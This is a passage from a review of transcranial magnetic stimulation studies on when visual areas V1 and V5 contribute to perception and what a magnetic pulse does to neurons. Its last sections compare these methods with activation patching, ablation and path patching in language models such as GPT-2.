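The delays are difficult to compare with those of other experiments, because Silvanto, Lavie and Walsh counted them from the moment the dots disappeared. They also set the length of the display separately for each person, so the same delay from offset meant a different delay from onset in different people. A later experiment by Koivisto and colleagues (2010) replicated the main result with the same way of counting, and de Graaf and colleagues converted its delays using the average display of 67 ms:

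| Critical window for early visual cortex | After the dots disappeared (ms) | After the dots appeared (ms, on average) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 87 |
| Second | 60 | 127 |

The V5 window fell between the two V1 windows. The V1 windows are only 40 ms apart, so the disruption from a pulse must have been short, or its effect in the first window would have lasted into the second. They are also close enough together that both lie inside the single broad dip that Amassian found with letters.

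A V5 window at around 100 ms falls well after the one Beckers and Zeki found, which had closed by 10 ms, and before the later window of Stevens and colleagues, centred at 146 ms. If we compared V1's second window from Koivisto's experiment with V5's from Stevens's, V5's would seem to come later. The order of two windows is therefore weak evidence unless an experiment tests the same people at both sites with the same stimulus. The experiment by Silvanto, Lavie and Walsh is more convincing because it did this.

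The order alone does not show that V5 sends the signals back to V1. V1 might be needed again because of signals from other areas, or because it is still exchanging signals with its neighbours V2 and V3, which the pulse probably also reached. An experiment on the visibility of shapes found the same sequence with parietal cortex in place of V5. Pulses disrupted perception over early visual cortex at 60 ms, over parietal cortex at 90 ms, and over early visual cortex again at 120 ms.

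It is also unclear whether the second window concerns awareness in particular. Koivisto and colleagues asked people to judge the direction of motion even when they had not been aware of it. On trials without awareness, people did better than chance without stimulation and with pulses in the first window, but were at chance with pulses in the second. De Graaf and colleagues conclude that both conscious and unconscious processing of motion needed the feedback in this task.

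### Later windows with complicated images

Experiments with still images have found V1 windows that come much later. In one by Camprodon and colleagues (2010), people decided whether a photograph showed a bird or a large mammal. Pulses over early visual cortex impaired their answers in the usual window around 100 ms and again at 220 ms, with a clear recovery in between. De Graaf and colleagues and Tapia and Beck report several other late effects, all from pulses over early visual cortex:

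| Task | Delays at which pulses did harm (ms) |
|---|---|
| Telling birds from large mammals | about 100; 220 |
| Deciding whether a scene contains an animal | 90 to 210 |
| Separating a figure from its background | 130 to 160; from 250 |
| Seeing an illusory figure | 160 to 182 |
| Searching for a single feature | 80 and 120 (pair of pulses) |
| Searching for a combination of features | 200 and 240 (pair of pulses) |
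| Searching item by item | 300 |
| Comparing objects away from the centre of gaze | 350 to 400 |

In two of these experiments, the researchers also stimulated lateral occipital cortex, a higher area involved in recognising objects. With the animal scenes, this area was needed only at 150 ms, so early visual cortex was still needed after the higher area had contributed. With the illusory figure, the higher area was needed at 100 ms and early visual cortex only later. A one-way flow of signals cannot easily explain either result.

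Experiments with simple stimuli have not found these late windows. De Graaf's laboratory repeated Camprodon's delays while people judged which way an arrow pointed. Performance clearly dipped when the pulse came near 100 ms, but pulses after 120 ms had no effect. Other experiments with simple shapes also failed to find a late window.

People are aware of arrows, so awareness in general cannot depend on whatever V1 does at 220 ms. The late windows are better evidence that the brain uses V1 again when a task requires detail. Supporters of the awareness theory can reply that feedback arrives sooner for simple stimuli, within the dip at 100 ms, but their case then depends on what that dip reflects.

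### What a pulse at 100 ms interrupts

Amassian's group thought the dip marked the period when information enters and leaves early visual cortex. Many later researchers attributed it to interrupted feedback, reasoning that the first signals arrive at about 60 ms and a pulse at 100 ms comes too late to disrupt them.

Visual masks offer some support for the feedback account. A mask that surrounds its target without overlapping it works best about 50 ms after the target. In monkeys, such masks leave the early V1 response largely intact and suppress the activity after 100 ms. A magnetic pulse at 100 ms follows the arrival of signals in V1 by about 40 ms, which is close to the best delay for a mask. But when Railo and Koivisto (2012) compared the two methods in the same people, the mask worked best at 33 ms and the pulse at 75 ms, only 15 ms after signals were presumed to reach V1. *Transcranial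 magnetic stimulation of the brain*, a consensus paper, reports that the dip is deepest at 70 to 100 ms, and the early end of that range is hard to reconcile with a pure feedback account.

Priming experiments test this more directly. A briefly flashed arrow speeds up responses to a second arrow that points the same way, even if the second arrow hides the first from awareness. Researchers commonly take this to mean that the first pass of signals is enough for priming. If a magnetic pulse interrupted only feedback, an arrow that it hid should still prime the response. Tapia and Beck found few relevant experiments, and their procedures differed, but pulses at 60 to 100 ms reduced or abolished priming in all of them. One experiment tested a wider range of pulse times and found that pulses from 30 to 90 ms reduced priming, while pulses from 30 to 180 ms impaired conscious recognition.

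De Graaf and colleagues therefore divide the dip in two. They think the pulse interrupts the first pass of signals until about 90 or 100 ms, then interrupts feedback and exchanges within early visual cortex until about 130 ms. Similarly, in a computer model of a small patch of visual cortex, the first pass alone could account for suppression at 70 to 80 ms, but suppression after 100 ms appeared only when the model included sustained activity or strong connections among its cells. The sustained activity need not come from higher areas, so the model does not establish that V5 or any other area must send signals back to V1.

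In *Dissociations of conscious and unconscious perception in TMS-induced blindsight*, Koenig and Ro looked directly for the two parts. Sixteen people saw a small horizontal or vertical line for 10 ms and then received a pulse at one of 11 delays from 55 to 155 ms. They missed the line most often at 65 to 75 ms and at 95 to 105 ms, and did slightly better at 85 ms.

The evidence for that recovery is thin. The two comparisons with 85 ms gave p-values of 0.049 and 0.028 only in one-tailed tests, which the researchers chose after seeing the curve. They also aligned each person's results to the delay at which that person did worst, and found that detection then rose and fell again. The rise is almost guaranteed, since any delay next to the worst one is likely to look better.

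Koenig and Ro's other finding, which is more robust, is that people guessed the line's orientation better than chance at every delay, even when they said they had seen no line. If the earlier window reflects the first pass through V1, the information they used for guessing may have travelled by another route. However, people who say "no" may have seen a little and been cautious about reporting it. One group found that the gap between seeing and guessing disappeared when they measured both in a way that removed the effect of this caution, but another group did the same and still found a gap.

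Even a perfect curve might not separate the feedforward and feedback stages. Silvanto cites recordings from monkeys in which V5 and several other higher areas responded on average only 6 to 9 ms after V1. Given the return times that Pascual-Leone and Walsh found, feedback could reach V1 while the first signals were still arriving. We therefore can't assume that a delay of 80 ms indicates feedforward processing or that one of 120 ms indicates feedback.

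Raffin and colleagues found in 2025 that bursts over early visual cortex beginning at 100 ms did not significantly impair judgements of motion, which challenges the feedback account. Defenders of that account could argue that the pulses were too weak, but Pascual-Leone and Walsh also used a V1 pulse too weak to produce phosphenes, and *Two critical periods in early visual cortex during figure–ground segregation* describes an experiment with pairs of pulses at about 85 per cent of the strength needed to produce them.

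A better reply is that the pulses may have missed V1's second window. If that window comes 60 ms after the dots disappear, it would have fallen between 110 and 144 ms in Raffin's experiment, depending on the length of each person's display. The late burst had pulses at 100 and 200 ms, on either side of that range. The first pulse could have disrupted processing in the window only if its effect lasted for tens of milliseconds, and the short gap between Koivisto's two V1 windows suggests that the effect may not last that long. The null result is therefore a reason to doubt a broad feedback stage from 100 ms onwards, but it is weaker evidence against a brief one.

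### Phosphenes without V1

The phosphene experiments remain the most direct evidence that V5 must send signals back to V1. But *Using brain stimulation to disentangle neural correlates of conscious vision* points out that phosphenes probably bypass many of the steps below the cortex involved in ordinary vision. They are also often faint. In monkeys, V5 feedback affected V1 more when the stimulus was faint than when it stood out, so phosphenes may be among the percepts that depend most on feedback. Silvanto and Campana see this as a puzzle for the whole account, because if feedback hardly matters for bright, clear stimuli, its absence does not explain why patients without V1 fail to see those too.

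Some phosphenes do not seem to require V1. *The Glamor of Old-Style Single-Case Studies in the Neuroimaging Era* describes SL, a patient blind in half of the visual field, who saw phosphenes when researchers stimulated parietal cortex on the damaged side. She rated them much as healthy people rate theirs, although she had no V1 on that side to receive feedback. *Characterization of Visual Percepts Evoked by Noninvasive Stimulation* found that healthy people still saw parietal phosphenes after researchers suppressed the part of occipital cortex that produces phosphenes. The researchers thought this part was probably V2 and V3, so their result is weaker evidence than SL's that phosphenes can occur without V1.

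The evidence from GY also changed when experimenters stimulated V5 in both hemispheres in quick succession and he saw two phosphenes, one of them in his blind field. Those who think V1 is necessary can answer that GY needed his intact hemisphere for this, and that its V1 may have been responsible. But V1 on that side contains no map of the blind field, so it could not have supplied the phosphene's position. GY had also lost his left V1 at the age of eight, and his brain may have reorganised in ways that make his results a poor guide to other people.

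By 2015, Silvanto no longer thought that feedback to V1 was the hallmark of awareness. On his newer account, people become aware of something when information about it is available across much of the brain, which requires distant areas to synchronise their activity. Signals passing between V1 and higher areas give that activity the right rhythm. A pulse over V1 just after V5 has responded would still abolish the percept, as Pascual-Leone and Walsh found, but by preventing the synchrony rather than by erasing a signal that V1 had to receive.

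## What a magnetic pulse does to brain tissue

A magnetic pulse acts by making neurons fire, although Beckers and Zeki described their experiment as "inactivating" V1 and V5, and many other papers use similar words. Any loss of function has to come from what this extra firing does to the activity already under way. The effect on the cells under the coil determines whether a pulse over V1 erases a signal or only upsets its timing.

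### Excitation first

According to the 2022 consensus paper *Transcranial magnetic stimulation of the brain*, the induced electric field mainly excites axons, the fibres that carry signals away from neurons' cell bodies, rather than the cell bodies themselves. Part of the evidence is the time constant of the tissue that responds, which is calculated from how much stronger a pulse must be to have an effect when it is shorter. In motor cortex the time constant is about 150 to 300 microseconds, similar to that of nerves outside the brain and much shorter than that of cell bodies. Drugs that block the sodium channels axons depend on also make motor cortex harder to stimulate.

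Detailed computer models of neurons suggest that axon endings are the easiest parts to excite, especially where the current runs along the fibre towards its tip. The consensus paper describes this as the most plausible account, but bends in fibres just below the cortex may also respond.

Some axons under the coil belong to cells elsewhere. An impulse that starts at the end of an axon can travel backwards to its cell body. A pulse over V1 could therefore excite the ends of back-projections and send impulses to the areas where those projections originate. The consensus paper mentions back-projections from V2 and V3 as a possible source of both phosphenes and the temporary blind spots that pulses cause.

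### Inhibition afterwards

A pulse excites some neurons that inhibit their neighbours. Mueller and colleagues recorded neurons in awake monkeys firing within 1 ms of the pulse, according to the review *Understanding the Effects of Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation on Neuronal Circuits*. The consensus paper describes a sequence in macaques that probably began with an axon, continued with an inhibitory cell and ended with a pyramidal cell, the main excitatory type in the cortex.

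In *Neural effects of transcranial magnetic stimulation at the single-cell level*, Romero, Davare and colleagues (2019) recorded 476 neurons in the parietal cortex of two monkeys reaching for an object. Pulses at 120 per cent of the strength needed to make a resting hand move affected 132 of these neurons, or 28 per cent. Of those, 77 per cent fired more, 17 per cent fired less and the rest did both. The usual response was a burst of firing that ended within 50 ms. One neuron fired more from 10 to 40 ms after the pulse, was inhibited for about 50 ms, and then fired more again until 250 ms.

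Other recordings show a similar sequence but very different durations. The following table combines Romero's results with animal experiments that the consensus paper reviews.

| Recording | Early response | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Awake monkeys, parietal cortex | burst ending within 50 ms | inhibition in some neurons; average response over within 100 ms |
| Rats, motor cortex | firing within 5 ms and again at about 20 ms | inhibition for 100 to 200 ms, then a rebound |
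| Cats, visual cortex (optical imaging) | brief local activation | suppression for several hundred milliseconds |
| Cats, visual cortex (single neurons) | more firing for 500 to 1,000 ms | suppression for up to a few seconds |

Romero and colleagues found no suppression lasting seconds. They suggest that earlier experimenters saw it because their animals were anaesthetised and had no task. The shorter durations are therefore a better guide to what happens in people during an experiment, although parietal cortex may not respond exactly as visual cortex does.

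Electrical stimulation can produce the same sequence. Yun, Mishler and colleagues (2023), in *Responses of Cortical Neurons to Intracortical Microstimulation in Awake Primates*, passed small electric currents through electrodes in monkeys' motor cortex. Neurons fired within 12 ms, and inhibition lasting up to 150 ms typically followed. Inhibition therefore seems to be a common response of cortex to a sudden burst of firing, however the burst begins.

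### How far the disturbance spreads

A model of the electric field in Romero's monkeys predicted that the pulse would activate a region about 20 mm across, but firing rates changed only in a region less than 2 mm across. If the same is true of people, the usual estimate of 2 to 4 square centimetres may be about a hundred times the area in which neurons fire strongly.

However, Romero and colleagues also found slow rhythmic changes in firing, below 10 Hz, well outside the small region of strong activation. They used a smaller coil than most human experiments use, and their method mainly picked up large neurons. The results therefore suggest that the pulse strongly activates a small region, but they do not show that the surrounding cortex is unaffected.

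Experiments on human V5, which has at least two parts, also suggest that the effects can be fairly local. In *A Direct Demonstration of Functional Differences between Subdivisions of Human V5/MT+*, Strong, Silson and colleagues (2016) aimed trains of five pulses at each part in people whose two parts were at least 10 mm apart. Pulses over either part impaired judgements of whether dots moved up or down, but only pulses over the front part impaired judgements of whether dots moved inwards or outwards.

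The early visual areas V1, V2 and V3 are harder to stimulate separately because they lie next to each other in folded tissue. A common method is to place the coil 2 cm above the inion, the bump at the back of the skull. Salminen-Vaparanta, Noreika and colleagues (2012), in *Is selective primary visual cortex stimulation achievable with TMS?*, modelled the field this produces and found that it affected different areas in different people. The upper part of V2 received the most stimulation on average. Aiming with individual brain maps made it possible to stimulate V1 selectively in only about half of the participants, because V2 was in the way in the others.

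The pulse can also affect V3. De Graaf and colleagues describe two people in whom a coil position chosen for its effect on vision produced a stronger field at the border of V2 and V3 than in V1.

In a later experiment, *Does TMS on V3 block conscious visual perception?*, Salminen-Vaparanta, Koivisto and colleagues selected people whose anatomy made it possible to separate V2 from V3. The field in the targeted area averaged 136 volts per metre for V2 and 138 for V3. Even in these people, the neighbouring area received 77 to 79 per cent of the field in the target. Pulses over either area made letters harder to identify and sometimes stopped people from noticing them, although pulses over V2 affected noticing more.

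A field of 77 per cent may be too weak to have an effect. Salminen-Vaparanta and colleagues cite an experiment in which reducing the pulse strength by about 15 per cent raised accuracy from chance to 100 per cent. If all areas have similar thresholds, a modest difference in field strength could stimulate one area but not the next. But V2 and V3 are connected to V1, so activity could still spread to V1 when the field there is weak.

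Depth is another problem, because the field weakens quickly with distance from the coil. *Mapping the visual brain areas susceptible to phosphene induction through brain stimulation* reports that the strongest effects were mostly on the outer ridges of the cortex. In one participant, the researchers could not target V5 because it was at the bottom of a fold. If a pulse fails to impair motion perception, the field may just have been too weak at V5.

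The disturbance can also reach areas far from the coil. In *Changes in Visual Responses in the Feline dLGN*, de Labra, Rivadulla and colleagues (2007) found that pulses over V1 in cats suppressed the sustained part of visual responses in the lateral geniculate nucleus. A pulse over V1 can therefore weaken V1's own input from the eye.

### Why the critical window can be narrow

A pulse lasts less than a millisecond, but its effects on neurons last from tens of milliseconds to seconds. Critical windows usually last tens of milliseconds. A window can be shorter than the disturbance because its width does not measure how long the disturbance lasts.

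A pulse does harm only if it disturbs the area strongly enough while the task depends on it. In a simplified form, the harm from a pulse at delay *d* is

H(*d*) = ∫ D(*t* − *d*) N(*t*) d*t*

where N(*t*) is how much the task depends on the area at time *t* after the stimulus, and D(*t* − *d*) is how strong the disturbance is at that time. D is zero before the pulse. People start to make mistakes only when H is large enough.

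Suppose a task needs V1 from 70 to 90 ms after the stimulus, and a pulse disturbs V1 strongly for 30 ms and then weakly for a second. Pulses delivered 40 to 90 ms after the stimulus would cause some strong disturbance during the critical period. A pulse at 100 ms would come too late, and a pulse at 20 ms would cause only weak disturbance during that period. If the weak disturbance changed no answers, pulses would impair the task only within a window at most 50 ms wide, even though each pulse disturbed V1 for more than a second.

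In this example, the window opens up to 30 ms before the task needs V1 and closes when the task stops needing it, so the end of a critical window is a better guide to timing than its start. But if the harm comes from inhibition that begins some time after the pulse, both ends of the window move earlier. This delay could help explain Beckers and Zeki's early window for V5. The neuron in Romero's experiment was inhibited from about 40 to 90 ms, which shows that a delay is possible but not that it occurs in human V5.

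A pulse can also disturb firing in two separate periods. When a pulse coincided with the start of the monkeys' hand movement, the average burst of firing ended within 100 ms. Yet neurons that normally became active later in the movement fired less than usual between 300 and 700 ms, and the monkeys took longer to grasp the object. Pulses 400 ms after the start of the movement did not slow them. Romero and colleagues therefore think the later loss of activity mattered more than the burst. But a pulse at 400 ms may also have come too late in the movement to slow it much.

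### How inhibition could produce Amassian's dip

Miyawaki, Shinozaki and Okada (2012), in *Spike suppression in a local cortical circuit induced by transcranial magnetic stimulation*, built a computer model that produces a narrow window in this way. This is the model mentioned earlier in which suppression after 100 ms required sustained activity or strong connections among the cells. It contains 1,000 neurons, each of which responds best to lines at a particular angle. Neurons that prefer similar angles excite each other, and all of them inhibit each other. The voltage *V* of each neuron changes according to

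C d*V*/d*t* = −I(ion) + I(syn) + I(aff) + I(TMS)

where C is the neuron's capacity to store charge. The four currents come from the neuron's own ion channels, from other neurons in the model, from the visual input and from the pulse. The model treats the pulse as an extra excitatory current that lasts 1 ms and is the same for every neuron.

In the model, the first spikes in response to the visual stimulus occur at about 66 ms. A magnetic pulse makes all the neurons fire at once and then inhibit each other. A pulse at about 75 ms eliminates the rest of the visual response. Earlier pulses have less effect because the inhibition has partly faded by the time the visual signals arrive, and later pulses have less effect because many of the spikes have already occurred. In the basic version of the model, a 1 ms pulse can therefore reduce the response if it comes between about 40 and 110 ms.

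Miyawaki and colleagues also removed the connections between the neurons and adjusted the input to keep the normal response about the same. The pulse still suppressed firing, but less strongly and over a narrower range of delays. Mutual inhibition therefore accounts for part of the effect, and each neuron's response to its own sudden firing for the rest.

In the model, an excitatory pulse can suppress a visual response at roughly the right times, but this doesn't show that suppression is why people make mistakes. Miyawaki and colleagues counted the spikes that remained after the pulse, excluding those in the first 8 ms because the pulse had caused them directly. The excluded spikes might themselves disrupt processing in the rest of the visual system, and the count doesn't include that effect.

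### Suppressed signal or added noise

Two common explanations of how a pulse impairs perception are that it suppresses the activity representing the stimulus and that it adds activity unrelated to the stimulus. The same pulse could do both, since a burst of extra firing often comes before inhibition.

Evidence for suppression comes from people as well as animals. If someone is tensing a hand muscle when a pulse stimulates the motor cortex, the muscle twitches and then becomes electrically silent for up to 200 to 300 ms. The consensus paper attributes about the first 50 ms partly to the spinal cord and the rest to the cortex. It also describes a rodent imaging experiment in which a pulse activated inhibitory neurons near the surface of the cortex and reduced the responses of deeper neurons to touch or other sensory input.

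The effect of a pulse also depends on its strength. In *Cortical Mechanisms of Single-Pulse Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation in Migraine*, two pulses of about 0.9 or 1.1 tesla reduced spontaneous firing in the visual cortex of rats, but pulses of 0.7 tesla or less had no significant effect.

The pulse makes neurons fire regardless of what the person is looking at, which is one reason to think it adds noise. Raffin and colleagues found that blood oxygenation rose under the coil, which also fits extra activity better than silencing. Abrahamyan and colleagues reported in 2011 that weak pulses can improve vision, which supports the same view.

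The consensus paper suggests that this improvement may be due to stochastic resonance, in which a little noise makes a weak signal easier to detect. If a faint stimulus brings neurons almost to the point of firing, a little added noise may be enough to make them fire. Stronger noise makes many neurons fire whether or not there is a stimulus, so their firing carries less information about it.

Added noise could explain why weak and strong pulses can have opposite effects. But a weak pulse could also help by making neurons more excitable, without adding anything that varies randomly from trial to trial. The improvement is therefore good evidence that not every pulse inactivates the cortex, but weaker evidence that the pulse adds noise.

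Adding visual noise to the picture can help distinguish the two explanations. If a pulse adds a fixed amount of noise in the brain, it should matter less when the picture is already noisy, whereas if it weakens the signal, people should need a stimulus stronger by the same proportion at every noise level. Harris, Clifford and Miniussi tested this in 2008 and found the pattern expected from a weaker signal. Their result supports suppression at the pulse strength and delay they used, but given the results with weak pulses, it may not hold in general.

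### A changed starting state

A third explanation is that the pulse changes the state of the cortex before signals from the stimulus arrive, so the same stimulus produces a different response. De Graaf, Duecker and colleagues tested this in *Spatially specific vs. unspecific disruption of visual orientation perception* (2015), using pulses that mostly came before the stimulus. Twelve people judged whether a small bar was horizontal or vertical. The bar appeared either in the part of the visual field that corresponded to the stimulated cortex or on the opposite side.

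The impairment was general when the pulse came 60 to 40 ms before the bar and local when it came 30 to 10 ms before it, which extended the laboratory's earlier findings for pulses 50 and 20 ms before it. These results held when the experimenters excluded trials in which the eyelid covered any of the pupil. The local effect suggests that the pulse had changed the cortex that would later process the bar. The general effect must have another cause, because the coil was over only one side of the visual cortex.

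Inhibition that lasted until the signals arrived could also explain the local effect. De Graaf and colleagues object that, in other experiments, some later pulses are less disruptive than earlier ones. If an early pulse worked by inhibiting the tissue until the signals arrived, a pulse closer to their arrival should disrupt processing at least as much. This objection is persuasive if the disturbance fades steadily, but less so if it alternates between excitation and inhibition, as it did in some of the neurons Romero recorded.

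Other experiments change the state of the cortex before the pulse. Pulses over V5 normally make motion harder to detect, but the consensus paper cites experiments in which the same pulses made it easier after V5 had been suppressed. It also describes experiments in which people looked at one kind of stimulus until the neurons that respond to it became less active, and the pulse then seemed to affect those neurons most.

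This suggests how state and noise may be connected. When someone sees leftward motion, neurons that prefer leftward motion are already active. If the pulse has a greater effect on the less active neurons that prefer other directions, it reduces the difference in activity between the two groups and makes the direction harder to judge.

Recordings from animals only partly support this. In Romero's experiment, pulses added less firing when neurons were already active in the task. In cat visual cortex, however, more activity before the pulse predicted a larger response. The state of the cortex clearly affects the response, but researchers cannot yet predict how a given state will change it.

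### Methods closer to inactivation

In animals, researchers can silence neurons more directly by cooling a patch of cortex, which stops its neurons from responding to their inputs until it is warmed again. The experiments that inactivated V5 in monkeys to study its feedback to V1 used this method. Cooling takes minutes, so it can show whether V1 responds differently without V5, but not whether V1 depends on V5 100 ms after a stimulus appears.

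Drugs such as muscimol, which imitates the brain's main inhibitory chemical, can silence neurons near the injection site for hours. Muscimol has little effect on axons that pass through the area, whereas a magnetic pulse can excite them. But the drug spreads gradually and wears off slowly, so it is no better than cooling for measuring timing.

Optogenetic silencing uses light either to inhibit excitatory neurons directly or to activate inhibitory ones. Firing can drop within milliseconds and recover soon after the light goes off. This method comes much closer than TMS to removing an area's output for a chosen period, although neurons can fire more than usual when the silencing ends. Researchers cannot use it for ordinary experiments on healthy people because it requires genetic modification and a way to deliver light to the brain.

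Even completely silencing an area affects other areas, because those connected to it suddenly lose an input. Experiments on songbirds have shown that this loss can disrupt a behaviour that does not depend on the silenced area. But experimenters who silence an area can measure how much of its activity they removed. With TMS, they usually know the coil position, pulse strength and estimated field, but not which neurons fired or for how long.

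If a pulse at a particular delay impairs performance, that is evidence that a sudden disturbance starting at that moment, in the cortex and fibres the pulse excited, interfered with the task. This evidence applies only to that pulse strength and brain state. With suitable controls, it can show that activity in or near the target contributes to the task during a limited period. It does not show that the pulse silenced the target, or that the target normally supplies a signal that no other area could.

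## Activation patching and ablation: what is changed and what is measured

TMS experimenters control the coil's position and the pulse's strength and timing, but not how the neurons respond. Researchers who intervene on an artificial network set a component's activation directly. The values they choose affect both what the experiment measures and how closely the intervention resembles a TMS pulse.

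### The patching procedure

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes patching as three runs of the same model. In its example, the clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model should complete with "Paris". The corrupted prompt names the Colosseum instead, so the answer becomes "Rome".

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save the activations of the components under study.
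2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the one saved from the clean run. Everything later in the network now works from the altered activation.
4. Compare the output with the outputs of the first two runs.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each of the other components.

If the model answers "Paris" in the third run, the patched activation was enough to change the answer.

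To measure partial effects, researchers use the model's logits, which are the scores it gives to each possible next token. The logit difference here is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", so it is positive when the model prefers "Paris". Recovery is the share of the gap between the two unpatched runs that the patch closes:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 2.5 in the patched run. The patch closes 4.5 of the 6-point gap, so recovery is 0.75. A patch that changes nothing scores 0, and one that fully restores the clean result scores 1. Some patches overshoot and score above 1, while others push the model further towards the wrong answer and score below 0. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) cuts off scores at 0 and 1 because its confidence intervals require bounded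 values, but this hides any overshoot.

Other measures can give different results. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the logit difference to probability because each component adds its output to the residual stream, which makes effects on logits roughly additive. Adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting probability. Counting correct answers is even cruder because it misses any change too small to alter the answer. TMS experimenters often have to rely on such counts, but they can reduce the problem by making the task difficult, as Stevens's and Raffin's groups did, so that small disturbances change some answers.

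The logit difference can mislead. In a corrupted run, the wrong answer has a higher logit than the correct one, so a patch that only damages the model may lower the wrong answer's logit and look like partial recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking each answer's logit separately.

The corrupted prompt determines which components the experiment can find. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the original prompt is "The Colosseum is in". Patching from a prompt about the Louvre locates components that process the landmark, whereas patching from an Italian version locates components that represent the language. A component that has the same activation on both prompts has no effect when patched, even if it is essential. TMS experimenters use control tasks for a similar purpose, but a pulse disturbs whatever the area is doing, not just the part that differs between two tasks.

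### Restoring and disturbing

The procedure above restores part of a clean run within a corrupted one, which tests whether an activation is enough to bring the behaviour back. Researchers can also put an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run to test whether the behaviour depends on the activation being replaced. Researchers call the first method "denoising" and the second "noising", although neither has to involve noise.

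A component can pass one test and fail the other. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) criticises papers that call a set of components "the mechanism" because changing them changed the behaviour. Other components might have had the same effect, and the behaviour might have survived without the chosen ones. Testing in both directions partly addresses this problem.

A TMS pulse disturbs activity in a visual area, interrupting the normal processing of a real stimulus. TMS cannot reproduce activation patching, because nobody can record the activity of V5 on one trial and write it back into V5 on another.

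### What replaces the activation

Researchers who disturb a clean run have several options:

| Replacement | What the component outputs | What this removes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | nothing | the component's whole contribution |
| Mean | its average over many inputs | whatever varies between those inputs |
| Noise | random numbers, or its normal output plus random numbers | more or less of the information, depending on the strength of the noise |
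| Resampled | its output on another real input | whatever differs between the two inputs |

Zero is an arbitrary value for many components, although zero ablation seems closest to a lesion. Later layers may rely on a component's average output, so removing it can disturb calculations unrelated to the task. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found in *Interpretability in the Wild* that zero ablation gave noisy results in GPT-2 small, an early language model, and used averages instead. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for such experiments, suggests zero ablation when no matched pair of inputs exists, but warns that it puts the network in an unnatural state by design.

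Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average, which keeps the output at its usual level but may be a value that no real input produces. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) applied this method to selected neurons in language models trained for medicine. Accuracy on one set of exam questions fell by 12 to 14 percentage points in four models, by 6 in another and by 28 in a sixth. The experiment did not repeat the ablation on an equal number of randomly chosen neurons, so it is unclear how much of the loss depended on the selected ones. Similarly, a TMS study without a control site leaves it unclear how much of an effect depends on the area stimulated.

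Corrupting a network's input with noise can change where a function appears to be located. Zhang and Nanda corrupted runs of GPT-2 XL either by adding strong noise to the words that named the subject or by swapping in a different subject, then restored five neighbouring layers at a time. With noise, recovery peaked clearly around layer 16. With swapped subjects, the highest recovery was a fifth to a half as large, and the peak was hardly noticeable. In a different task, an early attention head that normally helps GPT-2 small appeared to hurt performance when noise was used, apparently because the noise had destroyed its usual attention pattern. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise also breaks parts of the network it isn't meant to affect.

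Resampling avoids much of this because the replacement is an activation that the component produces on another input. The replacement also carries information from that input, so the result depends on which input the researcher chooses. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) criticizes papers for often leaving such choices implicit.

Of the four, noise is closest to a TMS pulse, provided that researchers add it to one component's normal activation during a clean run. Like added noise, the extra firing that a pulse causes is unrelated to the stimulus. The match is inexact because a pulse often also inhibits neurons afterwards, which is more like scaling an activation down. Zhang and Nanda's noise experiments have a different design, in which they corrupt the input and then restore parts of the network. Resampling is the least like a pulse, because it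 would be like giving V5 its response to rightward motion while the person watches dots moving left.

### When either of two parts is enough

A method that can only disturb components can miss some of their effects, as a calculation with two components shows. Let *a* and *b* be their outputs, each equal to 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. The final output is *y* = *a* + *b* − *ab* if either component is enough to produce the behaviour, and *y* = *ab* if both are needed.

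| Run | *a*, *b* | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean, with *a* disturbed | 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Corrupted | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted, with *a* restored | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |

If either *a* or *b* is enough to produce the behaviour, disturbing just one of them has no effect, but restoring just one recovers the behaviour fully. If both are needed, disturbing just one destroys the behaviour, and restoring just one recovers none of it.

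An experimenter who disturbs only one part at a time will therefore miss redundant parts and wrongly conclude that neither *a* nor *b* contributes. Most TMS experiments disturb one part at a time. Disturbing both together would reveal their contribution, but the experimenter has to know which parts to combine. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs.

Restoring activations can also miss parts of the network that matter. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Disturbing the clean run shows that the head, the neuron and both input words matter, but restoring one part at a time identifies only the neuron. The neuron's clean activation already contains the result of the earlier steps, so restoring it brings back the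 answer without them.

*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) addresses both limitations by scoring each set of heads on how much of an effect disappears when the researchers remove the set and how much returns when they restore it. The researchers change all the heads in a set together, so the scores include effects that no single head would have on its own.

### Tracing a circuit with path patching

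In the best-known study of this kind, Wang and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences. In a typical one, Mary and John go to a shop and John gives a drink to someone, but the text stops before the recipient's name. The correct next word is "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. The model gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3 per cent of the time, with an average difference of 3.56.

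An ordinary patch can affect everything later in the network. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, which limits a change to chosen routes, to find out which heads influence each other directly. Suppose a later head and the final output both use what head A adds to the residual stream. The researchers can give the later head an altered version of A's output while everything else receives the original. If the model's answer changes, the effect must have passed through the later head.

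Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards. They first found three heads with a strong positive effect on the logits at the final word. These "name movers" attend to a name earlier in the sentence and copy it. The team next looked for heads that influence where the name movers attend, and found four that make them attend less to the repeated name. Further back, they found heads that detect the repetition. The complete circuit contains 26 heads, most of which matter at only one or two positions in the sentence.

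Setting every head outside the circuit to an average value left the logit difference at 87 per cent of normal. However, the circuit is incomplete. The researchers searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, and for some sets the gap was 87 per cent of the original logit difference. Removing all three name movers from the full model reduced the logit difference by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over. The kind of redundancy shown in the two-component example therefore occurs in a trained language model.

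### Effects that depend on the rest of the network

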